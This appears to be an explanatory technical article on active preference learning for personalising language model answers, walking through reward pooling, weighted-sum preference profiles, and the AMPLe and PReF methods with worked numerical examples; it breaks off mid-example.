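# Active preference learning for personalising language model responses across several dimensions

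## Why a model would ask its user, and how preferences are represented

In active preference learning, a computer system finds out what a person wants by choosing which questions to ask them. A large language model can use this to fit its answers to one user along several dimensions, meaning any respects in which answers differ and users' wishes vary, such as length, warmth or rigour. Some systems use comparison queries, which show the user two answers and ask which is better. Others use direct questions about one dimension, such as how much technical detail the user would like. The system uses the replies to build a preference profile, which records what the user wants on each dimension and how much each one matters. This profile then guides what the model writes.

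*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask an assistant how best to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based treatment protocols, and the other is a patient with no medical training who wants plain advice to act on. An answer that suits one would serve the other poorly, and neither is likely to state their preference in the question. An assistant with no earlier data about the person faces a cold start. The same problem arises with long-standing users when a new task depends on preferences that their earlier conversations didn't cover. The assistant can guess, write for an average reader, or ask.

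### One reward for everyone

Standard training more or less teaches a language model to write for an average reader. It uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose usual stages Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use those choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The usual formula for the reward model assumes that all annotators share the same preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes fitting a reward model to pooled judgements as typical practice. Developers therefore treat the annotators' choices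 as the preferences of people in general. Managers and clients often decide which values those choices should favour, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Using one reward model for everyone sacrifices accuracy when people's preferences differ. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can always give the majority's answer, which fails 49% of users every time, or give each answer in proportion to its support, which fails everyone about half the time. A system that knows who is asking can give each person the answer they prefer. Where people agree, however, Barreto and colleagues show that a reward model that ignores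 identity can be the better choice, because it needs fewer examples to learn from.

People disagree fairly often about which of two answers is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two training datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the answer pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague request. One request was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Standard reward models treat such splits as noise. Those that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one answer about as firmly on divided pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed.

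Pooling also works like an election with a particular voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. In their analysis, a comparison records which answer won but not how much the choice mattered. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of the feedback favours other content over information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave that information out, even though the majority gains only a little and the poorer students lose a great deal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, repeats the Borda result but cautions, crediting Dai and Fleisig, that the classic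 impossibility theorems about voting are only suggestive here, because elections have a fixed list of candidates while a language model can write endlessly many answers.

### Scores, weights and a reversal

To treat users differently, a system needs a way to write the differences down. The most common scheme splits the single reward into parts. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, score every answer on d dimensions, which gives a list r = (r1, ..., rd). Each user has a matching list of weights, w = (w1, ..., wd), in which no weight is negative and all of them add up to one. The value of an answer to that user is the weighted sum

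U = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wd·rd.

Suppose the assistant has two draft answers to the back-pain question. Answer A is a clinical summary and answer B is a short, friendly guide. The scores and weights below are invented for illustration.

| | Rigour | Plain language | Warmth | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| Scores of answer B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | | |
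| Therapist's weights | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Patient's weights | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

For the therapist, A is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.70, and B is worth 0.46. For the patient, B is worth more. Both users accept the same scores and differ only in their weights. This is a strong simplification, but it makes learning a new user's preferences manageable because only a few numbers have to be estimated. The dimensions do not need names. Barreto and colleagues extract theirs from many people's choices, then keep them fixed and fit only the weights for each new user.

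If a profile contains only weights, and more warmth always counts as better, a user who dislikes warmth can give it a weight of zero but cannot ask for less of it. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) therefore records two things for each dimension: a value, such as "low jargon", and a weight for how much that value matters. It then grades how well an answer matches each value and takes the weighted sum of the grades. Each profile applies to one person on one task, since the same person may want technical terms while studying for a medical exam and plain words during her own medical emergency. A weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. This is acceptable for warmth and length but not for truth, so *PrefDisco* makes correctness a separate requirement that good style cannot offset.

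### Choices with noise

People do not always pick the answer that their weights would favour. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(U(A) − U(B)))).

β measures how reliably the user's choices follow the values. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows the user picks the higher-valued answer more consistently. With β = 5, the therapist above picks A about 77% of the time and the patient picks B about 92% of the time, because the two answers differ more in value for the patient. The formula uses only this difference, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a user likes both answers or dislikes both.

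The noise represents ordinary human inconsistency. Oh and colleagues mention ambiguous comparisons and pairs so similar that users misjudge them, and Liu and colleagues add differences in attention and expertise. In practice, the noise must also account for any preferences that the chosen dimensions leave out.

The formula also shows what happens when the two back-pain users' comparisons are pooled. If each supplies half of the comparisons, A wins 77% of the therapist's and 8% of the patient's, or about 43% overall. A single reward fitted to those figures puts B slightly ahead, which describes someone with a mild preference for B, though neither user has one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this nonexistent person a "mythical user". Averaging the two users' weights doesn't reproduce the pooled figure, because someone with the averaged weights would pick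 A about 35% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model can fit every individual and still fail to fit the population's pooled choices.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the best average value that any permitted model could give its users by the average value that the trained model gives. In the worst case, this ratio grows exponentially with β for RLHF. If each user contributes a single comparison, even the best method cannot guarantee a ratio below roughly β/2. These are worst-case bounds, not measurements of deployed models, but they suggest that better pooling can't fully repair the loss.

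### Choosing the next question

Earlier systems asked users to state their weights directly. Oh and colleagues object that few people can state their priorities as exact numbers. Picking the better of two answers is easier, but each pick carries little information and users tire, so the choice of questions matters.

A system of this kind keeps a posterior, its current probabilities over the possible profiles, and updates it after each reply. Suppose only the therapist's and the patient's profiles are possible, and they start out equally likely. The system shows A and B, and the user picks B. The probability of that choice is 23% under the therapist's profile and 92% under the patient's. Bayes' rule multiplies each profile's starting probability by the probability of the choice under that profile, then rescales the results to add up to one, which leaves the patient's profile at about 80%.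 Real systems do the same over a continuous range of weights.

The starting probabilities can be uniform, as in Oh and colleagues' system, or come from other people's profiles, as in Bose and colleagues'. *Agentic-Priors*, a paper from October 2026, uses a language model to supply them. Accuracy mostly varied little between language models. However, one older model produced such implausible sums of money that, on two of the three datasets, its probabilities scored worse on a measure that penalises misplaced confidence than starting with no information did.

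Active selection chooses each question by how informative its answer is expected to be, given the answers so far. Liu and colleagues give the general rule: compute an acquisition score for every candidate question, ask the one with the highest score, update, and repeat. Methods differ in how they calculate the score.

The idea comes from the game of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000, where a sensible player first asks whether it is above 500. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studied the same strategy for hypotheses that have no natural order. At each step, the method asks the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Identifying one of N hypotheses takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers, about ten for a thousand, and Nowak gave conditions under which the method needs at most a constant multiple of that number. If the method eliminated every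 hypothesis that an answer contradicted, one wrong answer from the user would eliminate the true one. Nowak's noise-tolerant version therefore lowers the probability of contradicted hypotheses instead of eliminating them.

The link to preferences came from robotics. People find it hard to demonstrate good driving by steering a simulated car, and harder still to give a manoeuvre a numerical reward. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare two trajectories, and generated each pair so that the answer would rule out as much as possible of the remaining space of reward functions. In a driving simulation, this method learned the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions. They then ran a study with real people. Oh and colleagues say both lines of work inspired their language-model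 system.

However, a question can be uninformative even when the predicted replies are evenly split. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the user two identical options gets the best possible score under the volume-removal rule that Sadigh and colleagues used, although the system learns nothing from the reply. Nearly identical options cause a similar problem, as when a household robot asks whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues instead score questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the user. It equals the system's uncertainty about the reply, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the user's profile. The second term penalises questions that the user would find hard to answer. In the back-pain example, the system predicts a 43–57 split between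 A and B, and asking the user to compare them yields about 0.39 bits of information. Comparing two copies of A yields none, despite the even split. The system can also use information gain to decide when to stop, which is when no remaining question is worth the trouble of answering. Other scores exist, and *APReL*, a software library from 2021, offers five. One of them, regret, suits designers who care more about finding the best behaviour than about knowing the whole profile.

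### From a profile to an answer

Once the system has estimated the profile, it has to change what the model writes. One way is to train a single model with the weights as an extra input. Developers show it many weight lists and reward it each time by the matching weighted sum, so that changing the weights later changes the answer. Another way is to merge models. *Rewarded soups*, a 2023 paper, starts from copies of a model, each tuned for a different reward, and blends their parameters after training. The user's weights can serve as the proportions of the blend, so developers don't have to train a new model for each person.

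Choosing among drafts requires no change to the language model. The model writes several drafts, the scoring functions rate each one, and the system returns the draft with the highest weighted sum, which in the example is A for the therapist and B for the patient. This takes extra computation, and the result can be no better than the best draft. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related but finer-grained method, reward-guided decoding, which shifts word probabilities as the model writes. It also covers systems that store a small set of parameters for each user, though one person's feedback is often too sparse to train them well.

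The simplest method describes the user's profile in the prompt, such as "the reader has no medical training and wants reassurance". Bose and colleagues do this with a fixed model, GPT-4.1. The method works with models whose internals are inaccessible, and users can read what the system has concluded about them. It suits profiles made of values such as "low jargon" better than profiles made of decimals, because it is unclear how a language model would respond to an instruction to weigh warmth at 0.3.

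### Why the users are often programs

Most experiments in this field use simulated users, programs that answer questions in place of a person. Usually the program is a language model with a persona and a hidden profile. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the program instead makes each choice at random, with probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula calculates from a fixed set of weights.

Simulated users make large tests practical. Li and colleagues' test covers about 10,000 scenarios, too many to staff with volunteers. A real person's preference weights are also not written down anywhere, so an estimate of them can't be checked. With a simulated user, the experimenter sets the true profile and can measure exactly how far off the system's estimate is. The experimenter can also control how the user behaves. Li and colleagues make their simulated users passive, meaning they answer only what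 the model asks, so a good result must come from good questions and not from a talkative user.

When the simulated choices come from the same formula that the learning system assumes, the experiment can show how quickly the system learns but cannot show that the formula is wrong. Simulated results also apply to people only to the extent that the simulation program answers as they would.

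## AMPLe: finding a user's priorities by halving the possibilities

Oh and colleagues built AMPLe (Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning) on the weighted-sum model and presented it in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It learns a user's weights from comparison queries alone. With two dimensions, the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, which makes AMPLe convenient for showing how active selection changes a posterior.

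### From a choice to new probabilities

Before the first question, AMPLe treats all lists of weights as equally likely. With three dimensions, the possible profiles fill a triangle. Each corner stands for someone who cares about one dimension only, and the centre for someone who weighs all three equally. In each round the user supplies a request, the system shows two answers to it from a pool, and the user picks one. The system then multiplies the probability of every profile w by the update factor

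L = (1 − 2γ)·σ(yβ⟨w, Δr⟩) + γ

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Δr lists the differences between the two answers' scores. ⟨w, Δr⟩ is the weighted sum of those differences, or how much more the first answer is worth than the second to a user with weights w. y is +1 if the user picked the first answer and −1 if they picked the second. σ is the S-shaped logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Finally, the system takes the most probable profile as its estimate, choosing at random among ties, and looks for the next pair.

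When γ is zero and β is finite, L is the Bradley-Terry probability of the user's choice, and the procedure is ordinary Bayesian updating. Earlier systems, including the driving simulator of Sadigh and colleagues, worked this way. Oh and colleagues instead set β to infinity and γ between zero and one half. An infinite β turns the S-curve into a step, so L is 1 − γ for every profile that agrees with the user's choice and γ for every profile that contradicts it. With γ = 0.1, L is either 0.9 or 0.1.

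Each pair of answers corresponds to a straight line across the triangle. Users whose weights fall on one side would pick the first answer, and those on the other side would pick the second. A reply raises the probability of the profiles on one side and lowers the probability of those on the other. Within each side, every profile's probability changes by the same factor, however far it lies from the line. In a plain-language summary, Oh and colleagues describe the update as a way to control how sceptical the system is of the user's replies. The closer γ is to one half, the less each reply changes the probabilities.

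### Why β is infinite

The case for an infinite β rests on a constructed example with two dimensions and a user who weights them 0.1 and 0.9 and never makes a mistake. In nearly all the pairs in the pool, the second answer is one point better on the first dimension and no different on the second. Anyone who gives the first dimension any weight picks the second answer, so the choice doesn't show how much weight they give it. Only one pair is informative. Its first answer is four points worse on the first dimension and one point better on the second, so only users whose first weight is below 0.2, including this one, would choose it.

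Suppose the system assumes β = 1 and draws its pairs at random. With β = 1, a user whose first weight is 0.1 would pick the better answer of a lopsided pair only 52% of the time, and a user whose first weight is 1 would pick it 73% of the time. The real user always picks it, so each lopsided pair pushes the estimate towards 1. Once the pool has 20 or more pairs, these pushes outweigh the informative pair, and the estimate settles at (1, 0), almost the reverse of the true profile, however many questions the user answers. Oh and colleagues' first theorem is that, with a finite β, γ = 0 and random pairs, the estimate is not guaranteed to approach the true profile.

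An infinite β makes the lopsided pairs harmless. On these pairs, all profiles predict the same choice, so the update multiplies every probability by 1 − γ and the rescaling undoes it. Only the informative pair has an effect, and it favours first weights below 0.2. The estimate is then a random draw between 0 and 0.2. The paper's appendix gives the expected distance from the truth as zero, which appears to be a mistake. The draws average 0.1, the true value, but a typical draw misses it by about 0.05. With an infinite β, the system learns only which side of each line the user is on, so it can't place the user more precisely than the lines in the pool allow.

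The theorem is also limited in scope, because its example depends on a mismatch between the assumed β of 1 and a user who never errs. If the assumed β were correct and the pairs varied enough, standard statistical theory suggests that the estimates would converge. But nobody knows a real user's β in advance, and because the weights must add up to one, the system can compensate for a wrong β only by distorting them. An infinite β is attractive in practice because designers no longer have to guess the value. They have to choose γ instead, which seems to need less care. When Oh and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 0.3, the results barely changed, whereas varying β in the standard update changed them considerably. However, the simulated user in that comparison made no errors, and γ is meant to guard against errors.

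### Choosing the next pair

For each pair in the pool, AMPLe predicts how likely the user is to pick each answer, averaging over the current posterior. The acquisition score is the smaller of the two probabilities, which is at most one half, so the highest-scoring pair is the one whose two answers are closest to equally likely. Exact averages take too much computation, so AMPLe draws a sample of profiles from the posterior with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard random-walk method, and averages over the sample.

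An even split can be worthless, as the example of two identical answers showed. Oh and colleagues remove pairs with identical scores from the pool. More importantly, an even split is always informative if the user errs at the same rate γ on every pair. Let u be the probability, under the current posterior, that the user's true weights favour answer A. The user then picks A with probability

p = (1 − γ)·u + γ·(1 − u).

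To compare this with information gain, write h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event, in bits. The system's uncertainty about the reply is h(p). If it already knew the profile, the only open matter would be whether the user slips, so

information gain = h(p) − h(γ).

The second term is the same for every pair. The first is largest at p = ½, which happens when u = ½, and shrinks the further p is from ½. AMPLe's score does the same, so under a constant error rate, halving and information gain rank all the pairs in the same order.

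Choosing the best next question usually isn't guaranteed to give the best sequence of questions, because a weaker question now might set up better ones later. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, proved that it does in this setting. If the error rate is constant and the questioner can split the possibilities anywhere, halving the probability each time also minimises the expected uncertainty at the end of the sequence. Each reply then provides 1 − h(γ) bits of information, or 0.53 bits when the user errs 10% of the time, compared with one bit when the user never errs. At that 10% error rate, ten replies reduce the uncertainty about a weight between 0 and 1 to that of an interval about 0.025 wide, compared with 0.001 for ten error-free replies. AMPLe can only choose among the pairs in its pool, so it may not always be able to halve the probability exactly.

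### Recovering from a wrong answer

Suppose there are two dimensions, rigour and warmth, and γ = 0.1. The weight on rigour is w, the weight on warmth is 1 − w, and the user's true w is 0.4. At the start all values of w are equally likely, so the best pair splits the range at 0.5. For example, one answer might score 0.5 higher on rigour and the other 0.5 higher on warmth. This user should pick the warmer answer, but reads carelessly and picks the more rigorous one.

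The system multiplies the upper half of the range by 0.9 and the lower half by 0.1. After rescaling, the upper half holds 0.9 of the probability. The next pair should again split the probability in half. The lower half of the range contributes 0.1, so the other 0.4 must come from the upper half, and 0.4/0.9 is 44% of the way through it. That puts the split at 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.5, or about 0.72. In a suitable pair, one answer scores 0.28 higher on rigour and the other scores 0.72 higher on warmth.

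This time the user correctly picks the warmer answer. The system multiplies the probability of each value below 0.72 by 0.9 and the rest by 0.1. It had given this reply a probability of one half, so rescaling doubles the results, and the probability of the lower half of the range rises from 0.10 to 0.18. The table shows the same process for three more correct replies.

| Question | Splits the rigour weight at | User's reply | Probability that the weight is below 0.5 |
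|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | above (wrong) | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.72 | below | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.60 | below | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.53 | below | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.43 | below | 0.92 |

The wrong reply multiplied the probability of the true weight by 0.2, and each correct reply multiplied it by 1.8. Three correct replies therefore slightly more than offset one mistake, and by the fifth question the system is searching in the correct half again. The reported estimate takes a little longer to recover. After four replies, the most probable individual weights are still between 0.50 and 0.53, because only these are consistent with all four replies. The weights below 0.43 become equally probable after the fifth reply.

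If γ were zero, the first reply would have set the probability of the lower half to zero, and no later reply could have raised it. The estimate would have gradually fallen towards 0.5 and gone no lower.

This protection requires extra questions. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, UserAlign, that omits it. UserAlign treats every reply as correct and discards any set of weights that contradicts it. If none are left, it falls back on the best-fitting set. The paper's convergence proofs cover only a slower version that tolerates errors. But mistakes matter less in UserAlign, because it looks for the best of 20 to 40 ready-made responses to one request and doesn't need a profile for later use. A mistake spoils one response, whereas a mistake in AMPLe's profile would affect every answer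 that the model writes from it.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The second theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to AMPLe's own settings. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the estimate misses the true profile by more than a small distance ε, and the bound falls with every reply. Precision is limited because the lines from all the pairs in the pool cut the triangle into cells, and replies to those pairs cannot distinguish between profiles in the same cell. The theorem therefore assumes that every cell is smaller than ε.

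In the main text, Oh and colleagues add that the bound tends to zero. The formal version in the appendix establishes only that it decreases, and a decreasing bound could still level off above zero. For the proof, they refer to Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*, whose corresponding theorem also establishes only a decreasing bound. Nowak explained that once a single hypothesis holds most of the probability, the reply to every available question is predictable, and learning can become very slow. He did prove that the error falls exponentially for a modified method, which picks at random between two neighbouring questions when their replies are strongly predictable but opposite. AMPLe keeps the unmodified rule. Oh and colleagues suspect that it also converges exponentially, but they leave the rate to future work.

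The theorem also places a demanding condition on γ, which must exceed the user's error rate on the hardest pair in the pool. A Bradley-Terry user with β = 5 errs 49% of the time on a pair whose answers differ in value by only 0.01. γ would then have to be about 0.49, and each reply would change the odds between two profiles by about 4%. Oh and colleagues say that their assumptions make the analysis tractable and that their experiments do not depend on them. The evidence that AMPLe learns quickly therefore comes from the experiments.

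A more obvious defence against errors is to ask each question several times and take the majority reply. Nowak analysed this too, and found that its guarantee requires more questions by a logarithmic factor. The guarantee also assumes that a user who errs once is no more likely to err when the question is repeated, but people who misread a pair of answers may well misread it again.

### Tests with simulated users

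Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe on three tasks. In Assistant, the model replies to conversational requests, and the dimensions are harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. A profile can give any of these a low weight, including harmlessness. In Summary, the model summarises Reddit posts and news articles, and the dimensions are labelled "first", "second" and "faithfulness". Existing reward models supply the scores for both tasks. Summary+ uses news summaries, which GPT-4 scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each request in the first two tasks, a language model wrote 320 answers under randomly chosen profiles. The experimenters paired these answers and sampled 1,000 pairs as the pool.

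Because the simulated user followed the Bradley-Terry formula, it made more errors on close pairs than on easy ones. With β = 5, about 10% of its replies were wrong in Assistant and about 20% in Summary. AMPLe assumes a single error rate, so the experiments test how it performs when at least one of its assumptions is false. They do not test the scores or the weighted sum, because AMPLe and the simulated user used the same ones.

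The experiments compared four variants, which chose pairs either by halving or at random and used either the standard update or the modified update, with an infinite β and positive γ. AMPLe combines halving with the modified update. The table gives, for the error-prone users, the percentage of pairs on which the estimated and true profiles would lead to different choices.

| | Assistant, after 10 replies | after 20 | after 100 | Summary, after 10 replies | after 20 | after 100 |
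|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, modified update (AMPLe) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Random pairs, modified update | 11.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Halving, standard update | 5.8 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 24.3 | 25.7 | 6.4 |
| Random pairs, standard update | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 12.4 |

AMPLe has the lowest figure in every column, but its lead in Assistant is small at first. After ten replies, it mispredicts 4.0% of pairs, against 5.5% for the simplest variant. That variant then stops improving, which fits the first theorem, and the gap widens. By itself, the modified update can do worse than the standard update, as it does on both tasks with random pairs and only ten replies.

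Oh and colleagues also had the model write answers from the profiles each variant had estimated after ten replies, and counted how often one variant's answer was preferred over another's. AMPLe's answers won 75.7% of the time against random pairs with the same update, 83.9% against halving with the standard update, and 82.4% against random pairs with the standard update. Under the standard update, halving lost narrowly to random pairs, winning 47.6% of the time, probably because halving a distorted posterior produces questions about the wrong region. In these tests, choosing questions well helped early on only when the system also interpreted the replies well.

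With the four dimensions of Summary+, AMPLe converged within 20 rounds when the user made no errors, and within 40 when about 10% of the replies were wrong. All four variants became less accurate as the number of dimensions grew, but AMPLe's accuracy fell the least. AMPLe also did somewhat worse when the request changed between rounds than when every pair answered the same request.

The main results use one true profile per task. Oh and colleagues picked profiles in parts of the triangle where the dividing lines are dense, to make the differences between the variants clear. This choice could exaggerate the performance of a method whose precision depends on the spacing of the lines. They therefore also divided the whole triangle into 12 smaller ones and averaged the errors within each after 30 rounds. AMPLe again had the lowest errors throughout.

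### Close calls

Halving and information gain lead to the same questions only while the error rate is constant, and people's error rates almost certainly vary. As the posterior narrows, a pair that splits it evenly has its dividing line close to the user's true weights, so the two answers are worth nearly the same to that user. In the worked example, the fifth question splits the range at 0.43 and the user's true weight is 0.4. If the user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 5, and the two answers' differences on rigour and warmth add up to 1, the user replies correctly only 54% of the time, but AMPLe treats the reply as 90% reliable.

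AMPLe's score also ignores how different the two answers are. Suppose two possible first questions both split the range at 0.5, but the answers differ by 0.8 on each dimension in the first question and by only 0.02 in the second. AMPLe gives both questions the same score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 5, however, the first yields about 0.45 bits of information and the second less than a thousandth of a bit.

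Studies with robots suggest that people notice this. Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people to compare simulated driving and object-tossing movements, and 12 to compare movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal, the earlier rule that AMPLe's score resembles, and 15 chosen by information gain. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people said they could not tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, participants also preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain the standard choice for preference learning.

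AMPLe could choose questions by information gain, using a more realistic error model, and still interpret the replies with its own update. It could also offer an "about equal" button, an option that reduced the number of wrong replies in simulations by Bıyık and colleagues.

### Given dimensions and fixed weights

AMPLe requires someone to choose the dimensions and supply a scoring function for each before the first question. Oh and colleagues consider this feasible because language models can now score text on almost any named quality. It is harder to handle a user who cares about something not on the list, because their choices will look like random errors and more questions won't help. Some systems avoid hand-picked lists by learning the dimensions from data.

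*20 Questions*, an earlier student project by Ryan at Stanford University, gives some idea of how much the available features matter. Ryan first trained a reward model on eight simple rules, such as preferring readable text or fewer line breaks. The system then used 5, 10 or 20 comparisons to learn how simulated users, who each followed one of three new rules, weighted the model's 128 internal features. For a user who always wanted the shorter answer, the learned weights predicted up to 86.8% of choices, and five comparisons were enough to reach that figure. For users who wanted more lowercase letters or more adjectives and adverbs, the best results were 61.7% and 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Information gain and volume removal performed about equally well and usually beat choosing pairs at random, but neither could make up for features that captured little of what the user wanted.

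The same project shows what can happen when a profile leaves out something everyone wants. Ryan tuned a language model on the learned preference for short answers. Judged on shortness, its answers beat the original model's 97.7% of the time, but when asked for an investigative report on homelessness in America, it wrote "It's sad." Ryan attributes this to the learned preference no longer including helpfulness. AMPLe's weighted sum can include helpfulness as a dimension, but it still gives each extra point on a dimension the same value, so it cannot represent a user who enjoys one joke and is annoyed by five.

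AMPLe also assumes that one profile fits a user in every context, which Oh and colleagues list as a limitation. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, give the example of a student who wants a proof when asking about a definition and numbered steps when asking for a computation. They simulated students who chose between answers in different teaching styles. Each student's weights stayed fixed for a session, but one feature measured how well a style suited the question, so the preferred style could change. Their system removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing randomly chosen styles. This was 54% to 57% of the reduction possible with the best fixed weights for each student, picked with hindsight, which would remove roughly four-fifths of the loss. Some of the remaining fifth comes from inconsistency in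 the simulated students' choices.

Fixed weights can therefore work for many different questions if the scores depend on the question, as AMPLe's do. They fail when the user's priorities change, as with the medical student in her own emergency. AMPLe would average her priorities from the two situations or treat one set as error.

The AMPLe experiments used simulated users rather than people. The noisy four-dimension test needed up to 40 comparisons of written summaries, whereas the robot studies required 30 judgements about short movements. A simulated user is as reliable on the fortieth comparison as on the first, but Oh and colleagues did not measure whether people would be, or how many would complete that many comparisons.

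## PReF: learning the dimensions from data before questioning the user

AMPLe can weigh only the dimensions its designers listed. PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) presented in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learns the dimensions from data instead. It keeps the weighted sum and the Bradley-Terry formula but works in two stages. In the first, the system uses many people's choices to learn a handful of scoring functions, called base reward functions, each of which is a dimension on which those people's tastes differ. In the second, the system questions a new user to find their weights on these dimensions.

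PReF's weights can be negative, unlike AMPLe's, so a single dimension can run from concise to long-winded and account for users who prefer either end.

### Factorising a table of choices

The first stage starts from a table with one row for each person and one column for each pair of answers. A cell contains 1 if the person picked the first answer and 0 if they picked the second. PReF assumes that the probability of a 1 for person i and pair m is

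P(i, m) = σ(w_i · Δr_m),

where w_i and Δr_m are the weights and the score differences, as before. Suppose half the people always pick the shorter answer and the other half always pick the longer one. The table then has only two kinds of row, each the reverse of the other, and a single dimension explains all of it. Real tables are messier, but six or eight dimensions may still capture most of the pattern. Finding the weights and the scores together is called factorisation, because multiplying the two smaller tables approximately reproduces the large one. A neural network computes the scores from the text of the request and the answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

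If either the weights or the scores were known, finding the other would be easy. With both unknown, many combinations fit the choices equally well. A weight of 2 on a difference of 0.5 predicts the same reply as a weight of 0.1 on a difference of 10. More generally, the program can mix the dimensions in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the weights without changing any prediction. Training can therefore drift towards extreme values or settle on a poor solution that depends on its random starting numbers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the weights or the scores tended to grow large, which made the system perform worse later.

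PReF stabilises training in two ways. First, it initialises training using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that approximates a table by combining a few row patterns with a few column patterns. PReF applies SVD to the raw table of ones and zeros, uses the row patterns as starting weights, and trains the network to reproduce the column patterns. It then adjusts the weights and the network together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Second, it penalises large weights. Across repeated training runs, results varied much more without the SVD start, especially for new users, and also varied more without the penalty.

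Rotating the dimensions and the weights together changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the fitting rule does not make each learned dimension match a quality that people can name.

### Fitting a new user's weights

Once the scoring functions are fixed, the second stage is ordinary logistic regression. PReF chooses the weights w that maximise

Σ log σ(y_s w · Δr_s) − (ρ/2)·‖w‖².

The sum runs over the replies so far, and y_s is +1 or −1, as in AMPLe's update. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a single best solution that a computer can find quickly. Before the first reply, the solution is zero on every dimension, which describes a user with no preference between answers. Each reply then moves the estimate away from zero.

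PReF keeps this one estimate instead of a full posterior. To decide what to ask, it also needs a measure of how far the estimate could be from the truth. It uses a matrix called the Hessian:

H = ρI + Σ σ′(w · Δr_s) Δr_s Δr_sᵀ.

H measures how much evidence the system has in each direction, and its inverse, H⁻¹, measures the remaining uncertainty. I is the identity matrix. σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 when the system considers the user equally likely to choose either reply and falls towards zero as the choice becomes more predictable.

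The acquisition score of a pair is √(Δrᵀ H⁻¹ Δr), which is proportional to the largest plausible error in the system's estimate of how much better one answer is than the other. Among pairs whose Δr has the same length, the score is highest when Δr lies along the top eigenvector of H⁻¹, the direction in which the weights are least certain. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the true weights probably lie within the region of error that the score is based on, although in their bound this region grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The growth affects every pair equally, so it doesn't change which pair scores highest.

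### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the first dimension is roughly formality, the second is roughly length, and ρ = 1. H starts as the identity matrix, so the system is equally uncertain in every direction, and PReF picks the first pair at random. Say the two answers differ by 1 in formality and not at all in length, so Δr = (1, 0). The estimated weights are still zero, so the slope is 0.25, and the question adds 0.25 to the formality entry:

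H = diag(1.25, 1), and H⁻¹ = diag(0.8, 1),

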